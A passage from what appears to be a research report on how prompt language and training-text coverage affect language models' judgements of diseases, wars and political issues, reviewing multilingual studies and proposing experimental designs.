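This would work well for rankings, but a new model has new training text, so a coverage slope could disappear even if the original finding was correct. For an open model, the researcher can commit to recounting coverage in the new training text by the same rules. For a closed model, a failure to repeat the result is harder to interpret.

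### What a positive, zero or negative slope would mean

A positive slope means that problems tend to rank higher in languages with more coverage of them, even with the user's country held constant, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the model may be responding to the content of Spanish text about Chagas instead of the amount, and its ranking may still partly reflect a guess about the user's location, despite the stated country.

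Regression can support a causal conclusion only if the researcher has accounted for other factors that could affect the score. Research on facts went through a similar stage. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) used a causal framework to estimate how counts of words appearing together influence factual answers, without retraining any models. Retraining experiments such as SIFT now test such effects more directly, and a positive slope in the regression would be a good reason to pay for a similar experiment on rankings.

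A slope near zero is ambiguous. In the crossed equation, b measures only the extra effect of text in the prompt language. If what the model learned in one language transferred completely to the others, the constants would absorb the whole effect of coverage and b would be zero, even if coverage determined the ranking. The slope could also be near zero because the counts are noisy or because the model always reasons in English.

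The wording of the question can also hide an effect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that moral judgements stopped varying by language when the prompt named an institutional failure outright. It argues that tests with such explicit prompts can't detect what a model has absorbed from each language. A very explicit scope statement might also hide differences between languages, so the experimenter should also estimate the slope from prompts that name a country but leave the scope open.

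The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. A slope of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03 rules out a large slope, but with a standard error of 0.4 the same estimate would rule out almost nothing, and the right conclusion would be that the study was too small.

A negative slope would mean that problems rank lower in languages that write about them more. This could happen if the model treats neglect as a reason for concern and so ranks a disease higher when a language's text seldom mentions it. It could also happen if much of the text is reassuring, as it might be in a country that has brought a disease under control. A more mundane possibility, worth checking first, is that the list of names is incomplete.

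### Working backwards from rankings to the corpus

Even if coverage affects rankings, a closed model's rankings are not enough to work out what its training text contains, because a high rank for Chagas in Spanish has several possible causes. Inferring coverage from the ranking is an example of what neuroscientists call *reverse inference*. They may know that anxiety produces a certain pattern of brain activity, then see the pattern and conclude that the person is anxious. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* explains that this works only if nothing else produces the same pattern.

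Bayes' rule, which *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies to brain scans, shows how much such evidence is worth. Let H be the hypothesis that a disease has a much larger coverage share in Spanish than in English, and let R be the observation that it ranks higher in Spanish. Then

P(H given R) = P(R given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(R given H) × P(H) + P(R given not H) × P(not H)]

In an invented example, 20 of 100 diseases have a much larger share in Spanish. With no country stated, 12 of those 20 rank higher in Spanish. So do 24 of the other 80, because of location inference, translation or chance. Of the 36 diseases that rise, 12 have the larger share, so P(H given R) is one-third. Even a disease that rises in Spanish probably doesn't have a much larger share there.

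Stating a country makes a rise in rank better evidence, because fewer other things can cause it. Suppose that 8 of the 20 diseases with the larger share still rank higher in Spanish, but only 4 of the other 80 do. Then 8 of the 12 diseases that rise, or two-thirds, have the larger share. However, the crossed design also misses more of the real cases.

Even a perfectly measured ranking wouldn't identify a single corpus. In the worked example, Chagas scored 2.1 below malaria in English for the user in Kenya. With a slope of 0.25 and a text ratio of 1 to 20, coverage contributes −0.75 and the constants −1.35. With a ratio of 1 to 400, coverage would contribute −1.50, and the gap would be the same if the constants contributed −0.60. Nobody outside the company knows the constants, so both corpora remain possible.

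Comparing languages removes the constants, but it shows only how the two text ratios differ. Ratios of 1 to 20 in English and 1 to 4 in Spanish give the same gap as ratios of 1 to 100 and 1 to 20. A small slope also magnifies errors. If the gap is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, and the slope is known to be exactly 0.25, the best estimate is that Chagas has five times as much relative coverage in Spanish as in English, but the 95% range runs from no difference to about 25 times as much.

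### Calibrating on models with open data

Models with published training text could supply some of the missing numbers. A researcher would measure how rankings relate to coverage in several of these open models, then test the relationship on another open model with a different corpus before applying it to a closed one. The open models would provide the probabilities for Bayes' rule by showing how often a disease ranks higher in Spanish with and without a larger share of coverage in that language.

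The nearest real example, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), concerns facts. It studied how models internally get from a subject such as Miles Davis to an object such as the trumpet. For some kinds of fact, one simple mathematical operation approximates this step for nearly every subject. The operation tends to work best for facts whose subject and object often appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues fitted a formula to OLMo, whose training text they could search, and used it to estimate how often words appeared in the training text of another model, GPT-J.

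The estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time. Always guessing the average frequency was that close 31% of the time. A formula that used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer was that close 42% of the time, which is a bad sign for rankings, since they are also based only on a model's output. Some errors were very large. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the estimates were within a factor of ten 49% of the time, against 41% for guessing the average.

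*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to estimate how much of a model's training text falls into broad categories such as web pages, code and books. The model writes freely, and a classifier sorts the results. The method measures how often the classifier mistakes each category for another, then corrects the totals for those mistakes. With six broad categories, the estimates overlapped with the true mixture by 94% to 95% for three of the four models tested, and by 79% for the other. With 87 programming languages, the overlap was only 30%.

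Similar categories are the hardest to tell apart. When the researchers tried to separate two collections of web pages, one a filtered version of the other, the overlap for one model fell from 95% to 42%. Two corpora that differ only in how much they say about Chagas would be at least as hard to separate.

The overall figure can also be good when the estimate for a small category is bad. On OLMo-3, which Luo and colleagues held out for a final test, the overlap was 86%, but the method put Wikipedia at 8.3% of the text, about 200 times the true figure of 0.04%. A single disease is a far smaller category than any category they estimated. The researchers leave multilingual text to future work.

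With enough computing power, a researcher could train models for calibration instead of relying on the few with open data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trained many tiny language models on different proportions of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, then trained another network to predict those proportions from the models' weights. To adapt this method to rankings, a researcher would vary the coverage of each disease in each language and learn how the rankings respond. But the paper's models had at most 150,000 parameters, and it is doubtful that anything learned from models so small would carry over to commercial ones. A closed model's tokenizer remains better evidence of the mix of languages in its corpus than its rankings are.

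## What studies of wars and diseases have found

Wars and diseases suit a test of the coverage explanation because researchers can compare a model's answers with death tolls. Researchers have asked models about both in several languages, but most of the questions were factual, such as how many people an airstrike killed or which disease a patient has.

### Deaths in airstrikes

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people died in particular airstrikes. They drew 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds at random from UCDP's records of individual events. Each question gave the attacker, the date and the place. They asked about the Israeli airstrikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish ones in Turkish and Kurmanji, a widely spoken form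 of Kurdish. GPT-3.5 translated the questions and answered each one 50 times in each language, always in a new conversation. The researchers coded the answers by hand, and native speakers checked a sample.

The death tolls were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In both conflicts, the model gave lower figures in the attacker's language. These are not ordinary percentages, because the researchers divided each gap by the average of the two figures:

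gap = (Arabic figure − Hebrew figure) ÷ [(Arabic figure + Hebrew figure) ÷ 2]

If the model reports 14 deaths in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew, the gap is the difference divided by the average, 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although 10 is 29% less than 14.

The averages leave out answers in which GPT-3.5 denied that the airstrike had happened or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 denials in Hebrew versus 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish versus none in Kurdish. Counting such answers as zero deaths would make the average gap more than 50%.

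Some of the wrong answers suggest where the difference comes from. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, GPT-3.5 often reported that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This is a garbled version of an event in 2021, when the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish captives. Turkish text presumably discusses those killings far more than it discusses most airstrikes on Kurds.

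GPT-3.5 also described the Israeli airstrikes differently in the two languages. When asked a more open question about what had happened, it mentioned killed children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. Such differences could affect a judgement of importance even if the model gave the same death toll in both languages.

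The results from the two language pairs rule out the simple explanation that a model reports more deaths in whichever language has more text. That explanation fits the Israeli airstrikes, since Arabic has about 380 million speakers and Hebrew about 9 million. But for airstrikes on Kurds, the figures were higher in Kurdish (Kurmanji), which has only 15 to 20 million speakers, than in Turkish, which has 90 to 100 million. The share of each language's text that covers the airstrikes could still explain the results, because airstrikes on Kurds can take up a large share of a small body of Kurdish text.

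The questions did not include the user's location, so GPT-3.5 might also have taken Hebrew as a sign that the user was Israeli and given an Israeli account of events. The researchers point out that these two conflicts are among the most likely to show a language effect, because the two sides in each are so clearly divided by language.

### Why the Arabic news reports complicate the result

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested whether GPT-3.5 gives higher death tolls in Arabic because it repeats higher tolls from Arabic text. They searched a news database for Arabic reports published within three days of each airstrike. The tolls in those reports matched UCDP's, and GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher than both. Even its Hebrew figures were higher than the tolls in the Arabic news. The Hebrew answers were therefore probably closer to the recorded tolls on average, although Arabic text very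 likely contains more about these airstrikes.

Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that GPT-3.5 could not connect an obscure airstrike with its own death toll, and instead gave the toll of a better-known attack or a running total for a longer period. Well-known attacks tend to be deadlier, and which attacks are well known differs by language. This effect of coverage would depend on how much people write about other events, so a regression that compares each problem's score only with that problem's own coverage could miss it. In an issue ranking, for instance, a little-known war might rank high because the model confuses it with a famous one in the same region.

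The researchers found a Turkish report that gave a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes, and it reported one death where UCDP recorded five. If the training text was similar, GPT-3.5 had very little to recall in Turkish, which could be a simpler explanation for the denials.

The database contained no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so the researchers couldn't compare coverage between the two languages of either conflict. Besides news, GPT-3.5 also learned from social media and blogs, which may explain why, in a check of five airstrikes, its Arabic descriptions were more negative in tone than the Arabic news.

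### Newer models and the war in Ukraine

The airstrike study, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), first appeared in July 2023, so its main results describe a model that is more than three years out of date. The published version adds a check on GPT-4 with ten airstrikes from each conflict. Again, the figures were higher in the language of the group under attack, and denials were more common in the attacker's language. GPT-4's answers contained fewer denials overall, but also fewer exact numbers. Nobody seems to have repeated the airstrike questions on current models.

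The closest recent test is *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, which used GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and can range from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, meaning that the models leaned towards Ukraine, but they leaned further in Ukrainian (−70) than in Russian (−45). Much newer models therefore still show a difference between the languages of two warring sides.

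Countries whose scores leaned more towards Russia tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 in 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine (−0.71 among 41 donors). Part of this pattern could come from poor comprehension of some languages. A model that barely understands the statements will rate both kinds more alike, which moves the score towards zero. The score closest to zero was −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with very little text online. Languages with little text are mostly spoken outside Europe, where support for Ukraine is also weaker. However, poor comprehension can't explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, or the one between Mandarin Chinese (−43) and Swedish (−54), since current models handle all four languages well.

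The study suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may have caused the differences, but it did not examine any training text. It also measured agreement with statements rather than how serious the models considered the war.

Other studies of conflicts suggest that the text in a language explains only part of the difference between prompt languages. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on the same base, Gemma 3, on ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine in three languages. Developers had trained some of the models further for Ukrainian or Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian narratives least when the question was in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected them most strongly. Because the four models share their original training, the differences between them must come from what developers did afterwards.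 Such changes could also cause a commercial model to answer differently in different languages.

*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested older chatbots on atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. Google's Bard was least accurate in Russian, and Microsoft's Bing Chat was least accurate in Ukrainian. In those languages, at most about 30% of each chatbot's answers were correct. If the text available in each language had determined accuracy, both chatbots should have done worst in the same language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching between English, French, Russian and Chinese did not significantly change which countries four models favoured.

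Comparing the languages of the two sides in a war may also give unusual results. *Framing War Across Languages* found that Wikipedia's language editions differed systematically in how they portrayed wars involving their own communities, but portrayed other wars in much the same way. Most wars on a worldwide list involve few of the languages in a typical experiment, so the airstrike results may overstate how much an issue ranking would change between languages. But the Wikipedia study measured how articles portray each side, and two languages can portray a war alike while giving it very different amounts of attention.

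### Forecasting conflicts that get little news coverage

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* measured attention directly. For 22 countries, it divided the average monthly number of English-language news articles about conflict by the average monthly number of conflict events that ACLED recorded, from January 2020 to February 2026. The study calls the result the *attention ratio*:

attention ratio = news articles per month ÷ conflict events per month

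The ratio was 0.29 in Myanmar, 1.02 in South Sudan, 4.21 in Ukraine and 63.9 in Israel. The highest ratio was 224 times the lowest. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but its ratio was ordinary because it also had the most events. Belarus and Poland had some of the highest ratios because they had almost no conflict events to divide by, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that the press is giving a war too much attention.

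This measure differs from coverage share, but it is useful for choosing problems whose coverage is out of proportion to their size. Like the counts of conflict phrases in the Dolma corpus, it covers only English. It also counts events rather than deaths, so a protest and a massacre can count equally.

The study then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether conflict deaths in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. In the main test, the models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted such a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the lowest ratios, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the highest ratios, and missed the five that occurred. The study concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting.

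The results for individual countries make coverage a less convincing cause. Llama also predicted a rise in all 30 cases from Israel, which had the highest attention ratio, and in all 30 from Ukraine. Its predictions of a rise seem to follow a country's reputation for war more closely than the number of articles per event. Giving the same answer every month is also unsurprising when a model has no recent figures.

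Poli Nemkova, who conducted the study, interprets the pattern as an effect of training text but cautions that it is only a correlation, since neither model's training text was available. Another possible cause is that records from countries with little coverage are too sparse for anyone to forecast well. As evidence against this explanation, Nemkova found that a simple statistical model using recent deaths and events, but not the country's name, did about as well in those countries as elsewhere. However, the language models had no such figures in the main test, so the comparison is unequal. When Nemkova gave them event counts for three earlier months, their overall forecasts became worse, although event counts are less informative than deaths.

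This study can't show whether prompt language has an effect because all its prompts were in the same language. The models might have given the same blanket answers in Burmese, or different ones that followed Burmese news. Forecasts are also a poor substitute for judgements of importance. The question compared each country with its own recent past, so a small war could count as escalating while a much larger one stayed as deadly as before.

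Nemkova's earlier paper, *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), used prompts in seven languages, including Burmese and Lingala. But the models classified reports included in the prompt, which tests reading more than recall. Combining the two designs would be a sensible next step.

### Rare diseases in ten languages

A language model's medical knowledge can be fairly stable across languages. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, 2025) turned 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases into short descriptions in ten languages. They asked GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B, a model with extra medical training, for a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

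GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 19.9% of cases in English and in between 16.9% (Japanese) and 20.6% (Dutch) of cases in the other nine languages. The differences between languages were statistically significant but small. Only about 1% of web pages are in Czech, compared with 43% in English, yet GPT-4o still scored 18% in Czech. If the model had relied only on text in the language of the question, accuracy should have fallen much more. This suggests much more transfer between languages than in the training experiments with invented facts, perhaps because GPT-4o is a far larger model or because many medical terms are similar across languages.

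The setup may partly explain this stability. The prompts asked for the diagnoses in English and included an English example, which could have led the models to draw on English text. However, answering in the prompt language made no consistent difference in a check of 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish. The descriptions listed symptoms in standard medical terms, which left little room for differences in everyday wording. The models may also have seen some of the published cases in training. All ten languages have plenty of text, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less, such as Swahili or Hausa.

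A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different answers in them. GPT-4o's first diagnosis was wrong in about four-fifths of cases, and its wrong guesses could have differed between languages. If a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess diseases that are widely discussed in the prompt language, coverage is affecting its choices. Chimirri and colleagues have published their results for all ten languages, so someone could test this without querying the models again.

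Stability across languages also depends on the model. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* tested models on 121 rare diseases in English and Chinese. Qwen2.5, from a Chinese developer, did about equally well in both languages, while Meta's Llama 3.1 did better in English.

### Tropical diseases and the patient's location

A stated location affects how models diagnose tropical diseases. The best evidence comes from TRINDs (Tropical and Infectious Diseases), a set of questions that *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) introduced. Its 52 imaginary patients, including a man with sleeping sickness in Angola's Uíge province, live in places where their diseases are common.

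Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, gave these cases to Gemini Ultra, varying the details included. The model was right 46.8% of the time from symptoms alone and 61.5% with the full description, which added the patient's age, gender, location and risk factors, such as owning animals. Changing the patients' location to San Francisco generally lowered accuracy. The drop was smallest when the description included full symptoms and risk factors.

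Some of that drop is reasonable, since a doctor in San Francisco would also suspect sleeping sickness less. But the pattern suggests that location matters most when the model has little other information. If a user asks only which disease is most important, the model has almost none, so a guess about where the user lives could have a large effect on an issue ranking. However, these tests stated the location and did not show that a model would infer it from the language.

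Asiedu and colleagues also had the 52 cases translated into French, and the accuracy of Gemini Ultra, a 2024 model, fell from 61.5% to 46.0%, or by about eight cases. The French versions still gave the patient's location, so the drop is unlikely to come from the model assuming a different one. It could come from weaker knowledge in French or from the translation, which one person made. A newer comparison of English and French, *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), also found that language affected accuracy.

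### Locally common diseases in Portuguese and Hausa

If local text improves what a model knows about local diseases, the model should do relatively well in Portuguese on diseases that are common in Brazil. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, provide a partial test with 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. The 219 tropical cases include 71 of tuberculosis, 21 of Chagas disease and 16 of dengue. The table shows how often each model gave the right diagnosis.

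| Model | All cases: Portuguese | All cases: English | Tropical: Portuguese | Tropical: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 63.9% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| Sabiá-4 | 43.4% | 54.1% | 51.3% | 58.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.1% | 52.3% | 44.6% | 60.1% |

All four models did better in English than in Portuguese throughout, but for three of them the gap was smaller on the tropical cases. For o3-mini it shrank from about 8 percentage points to 4, while for MedGemma, a medical model trained mostly on English, it grew. We would expect a smaller gap if Portuguese text covers these diseases relatively well, but with only 219 cases, the narrowing could be chance.

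Souza and colleagues conclude from the models' good results that the training text covers tropical diseases well. But they did not count any text, and the models may have done well because the tropical cases had more distinctive symptoms. Inferring what a corpus contains from a model's ranking is the same kind of reverse inference.

The other tasks showed little or no advantage for English. When the models listed several possible diagnoses, three of the four did as well in Portuguese as in English, or slightly better. So a model may recall much the same candidates in both languages and still choose differently among them. Ranking issues requires this kind of choice, so stable recall wouldn't guarantee a stable ranking. But the tasks used different scoring methods, so the comparison is loose.

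Small models often answer too poorly in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, for their priorities to be tested. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, all common in the region. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the answers from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. Five models small enough to run on a personal computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sometimes answered in Swahili. A larger Gemini model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

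The study has only 128 answers, but the drop for the small models is too large to ignore. If such a model ranked malaria lower in Hausa than in English, the most likely reason would be that it hadn't understood the question. An experimenter should therefore check that a model can answer basic questions about each disease in a language before interpreting its ranking in that language.

### Missing links to an issue ranking

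All of these tests lack a judgement of importance. The table shows what the main ones measured and what else they would need.

| Test | Coverage | Magnitude | Location inference | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airstrike deaths | Some Arabic and Turkish news | Recorded deaths | Not separated from language | Hebrew and Kurdish text counts, stated user country |
| Statements about Ukraine | Not measured | Not measured | Not separated from language | Text counts, stated user country |
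| Conflict forecasts | English news articles | Conflict events and deaths | Not tested | Prompts in other languages |
| Rare diseases | Only each language's share of the web | Not measured | Not tested | Text counts for each disease |
| TRINDs | Not measured | Not measured | Patient's location varied, but not inferred | Text counts, locations varied in French too |
| Brazilian cases | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested | Text counts for each disease |
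| Hausa questions | Not measured | Not measured | Not separated from language | Text counts, a wider range of diseases |

The airstrike study would be the easiest to extend. A researcher could show a model two airstrikes at a time and ask in each of the four languages which was more serious, specifying that the user is in a particular third country. Some questions would include UCDP's death tolls and others would not. If the model's choices differed between languages only when the tolls were missing, the differences would probably come from what it recalled about each attack. If the choices still differed when the tolls were included, the language would be affecting how the model weighs the attacks. The researcher could then compare those differences with the amount of text about each attack in the four languages.

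## What studies of political opinions and famous people have found

Researchers have studied how prompt language affects a model's political opinions much more often than how it affects the model's ranking of problems. They have also asked models in many languages to name the greatest people in various fields. The results help predict how rankings of problems will vary by language, but opinion, fame and importance are different things.

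A model's *stance* on immigration is whether the model supports or opposes it. A model can take opposite stances in two languages while ranking immigration fifth among a country's issues in both. Suppose immigration takes up 10% of political writing in two languages, but most of that writing is favourable in one and hostile in the other. A model that follows the text in each language will take different stances even though the share is the same. Fame, by contrast, depends mostly on how much people write about someone and much less on whether they approve. Importance could depend on both the amount of writing and its attitude. A difference in stance between languages is therefore, at best, evidence that a model has absorbed what each language's text says, not that the amount of text matters.

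### Where a model puts the middle

*Clash of Languages* examined passages that eleven models from nine developers wrote in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and climate change. For each topic in each language, the researchers asked every model for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. The passages included news articles, editorials and reports.

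Software then turned each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to distinguish the passages in favour from those against. They used it to score the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to 1 (like the case for). They did this with three embedding programs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They call this average the combination's *neutral point*.

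Since the model writes both sides itself, researchers don't have to define what neutral writing on immigration looks like in Thai. However, the neutral point can move when only one side changes. If a model's case against immigration is fierce in English but mild in Thai, the midpoint between its two sides will be more favourable in Thai. The same balanced article would then seem to lean against immigration in Thai but not in English. The scores are also rough for single passages. They correlated at 0.31 to 0.37 with human readers' ratings, while two English readers' ratings correlated at 0.64 with each other. Averages for whole topics agreed better with the readers (0.51 to 0.77).

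The next table divides up the variation in the scores.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Passages within one combination | 88.0% | – |

Within the 12% of the variation that is systematic, prompt language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. The other 88% is variation among neutral passages written by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic, mainly because their prompts were worded differently. If issue rankings vary in the same way, comparing one answer in Spanish with one in English will reveal almost nothing about the effect of language.

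Particular combinations of language and topic account for 6.4 points of the 7.4% due to language, and a language's general lean across all topics accounts for only 1.0. This is promising for finding differences in rankings, because an effect that varies by topic can reorder problems, whereas a general lean would push them all the same way. The topic-specific effect was largest for democracy and gender and smallest for renewable energy. The widest gap between two languages was on democracy, where neutral passages in Arabic leaned towards the case for it and those in Japanese leaned towards the case against. The researchers had expected language to matter more for topics that involve values than for technical ones, but found no clear difference.

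Language may still make little difference to the order of items that are far apart. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) placed models on the political compass, a chart with an economic axis and a social one, using prompts that expressed different ideologies in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But in every language, answers to libertarian-left prompts stayed closer to the libertarian-left part of the chart than to the authoritarian-right part. By analogy, switching languages might swap two problems of similar importance, such as dementia and malaria, but is unlikely to lift a minor problem to the top of the ranking. The shifts were also no larger in languages with little text, as Slovenian and Bulgarian could move the results about as much as French or German.

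### Shared text or shared translations

*Clash of Languages* found a similar language pattern in all eleven models. The correlation between each model and the average of the other ten was 0.61 overall and 0.35 at its lowest. When the researchers shuffled the language labels 500 times, the average correlation was about zero.

Shared training text could explain this. Developers draw on many of the same web pages, so if Chinese pages describe public transport favourably, every model should learn to do so in Chinese. The translations could also explain it, because all eleven models received the same translated prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 had translated each phrase once, including "urban mobility", which stood for public transport in some prompts. If the Chinese phrase happens to sound modern and attractive and the Portuguese one sounds bureaucratic, all eleven models could write more favourably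 in Chinese regardless of their training text. The models may also make similar guesses about the user's country, as they tended to in the LocQA test.

If bad translations caused the language effect, the errors are more likely to be in the topic-specific phrases than in words such as "about" and "regarding". Those words appeared with every topic, so mistranslating one should move all topics in roughly the same direction, but most of the language effect differs by topic. The translation audit found few problems with the topic-specific phrases. None of the 420 topic names and position phrases failed both kinds of automatic check, and only 30 of the 1,050 subtopic phrases did.

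An accurate translation can still have different associations from the original. A model learns those associations from text in the language, so explaining a slant by the translation overlaps with explaining it by what the language writes about the topic. Another correct translation should remove a slant that comes from the phrase, but not one that comes from the topic. A researcher could commission a second, independent set of translations, use it for half of the models and the first set for the rest, and see whether each half's results still predict the other's. The same test would work for issue rankings.

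The researchers also checked whether the pattern followed the values of each language's speakers. For eleven topics, they compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey and found no significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests. With only 16 languages, they could have missed weak or moderate correlations. The languages also didn't group by "civilisation", as defined by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The most similar pairs included Spanish and Russian (a correlation of 0.67 across topics) and Hindi and Swahili (0.50).

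This failure isn't strong evidence against an effect of training text, because what people tell pollsters can differ a lot from what others write online. The results for Spanish and Portuguese are harder to reconcile with such an effect. It should make two such closely linked languages similar, but their correlation, calculated from the study's published averages, is only about 0.37, compared with 0.39 for Greek and Chinese. Correlations across 14 topics are imprecise, so this is only a reason for doubt.

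### Scoring topics as "important and positive"

An informal test in March 2026 came closer to asking about importance. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored various topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", in four languages, 20 times each.

Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The two larger models gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

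The wording makes it impossible to tell from the scores whether judgements of importance changed. Suppose a model rates abortion at 80 for importance and 60 for approval, and reports only the average, 70. If approval falls to 20 in Arabic while importance stays at 80, the reported score drops to 50. It would also drop to 50 if importance fell to 40 and approval stayed at 60. A fall in approval seems more likely here, since many Arabic-speaking societies disapprove of the topics whose scores fell.

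The question would hardly make sense for a list of problems. Malaria is very important and not at all positive, so a model could reasonably give it 100, 50 or 0. If the model interpreted the question differently in Arabic and English, its ranking would change even if its priorities didn't. Asking about importance alone would avoid this, with a separate question about approval if that is also of interest. "Society" is ambiguous too, because in an Arabic prompt it could mean Arab society or the whole world.

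Even where changing the language changes the values a model expresses, those values may still be far from its users' own. According to The Argument, an online magazine, AI models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't hold them. This fits the Arabic results, because scores can fall in Arabic and still be higher than most Arabic speakers would give. A ranking in Arabic could similarly move toward local priorities without matching them.

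### Swiss ballot questions in four languages

The clearest recent evidence of agreement comes from Switzerland, which publishes official information on its referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote yes or no on 48 national proposals from 2021 to 2026. The main comparison used the short official summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of these questions in German, which left eight models. The table shows the two most consistent and the two least consistent.

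| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4's answer varied by language on only one proposal, while Mistral's varied on half of them. Mistral's Romansh figure is uncertain because the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as "no" would lower its share of yes votes to about 48%. Refusals do not explain Llama's preference for "yes" in Italian.

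GPT-5.4 may be consistent across languages partly because it has memorized the results. Its German answers matched the real outcome 97.9% of the time, and a model that has memorized an outcome can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but only a few models had enough later votes for a useful check.

The causes of disagreement that matter most for issue rankings also have little effect on ballot questions. The questions concern Switzerland, so the model doesn't have to guess which country is meant. The official summary explains the proposal, so the model's answer depends less on what it recalls from text in each language. If differences in coverage cause the disagreement, answers to ballot questions should differ only slightly between languages. A model that answers Swiss ballot questions consistently across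 languages could still rank the world's diseases differently in each language when it has to do so from memory.

Mistral's and Llama's differences don't look like effects of coverage either. A model that answers yes to 94% of proposals in Italian seems to favour yes in that language whatever the subject. Barmettler also found no sign that the models' German and French answers differed on the proposals where German- and French-speaking cantons had voted differently (a correlation of −0.23, not significant), though a test with 48 votes could have missed a moderate link. Ranking issues doesn't involve yes-or-no answers, but a similar bias could appear as a preference for the first option in a pair.

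### Famous people and national histories

Goethals's study of famous people put questions such as "Who is the most influential economist?" to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 in ten languages. The questions covered 15 occupations and used five adjectives, including "greatest", "most important" and "most famous". Each model answered each question five times, giving 11,250 answers. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. For every occupation, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers.

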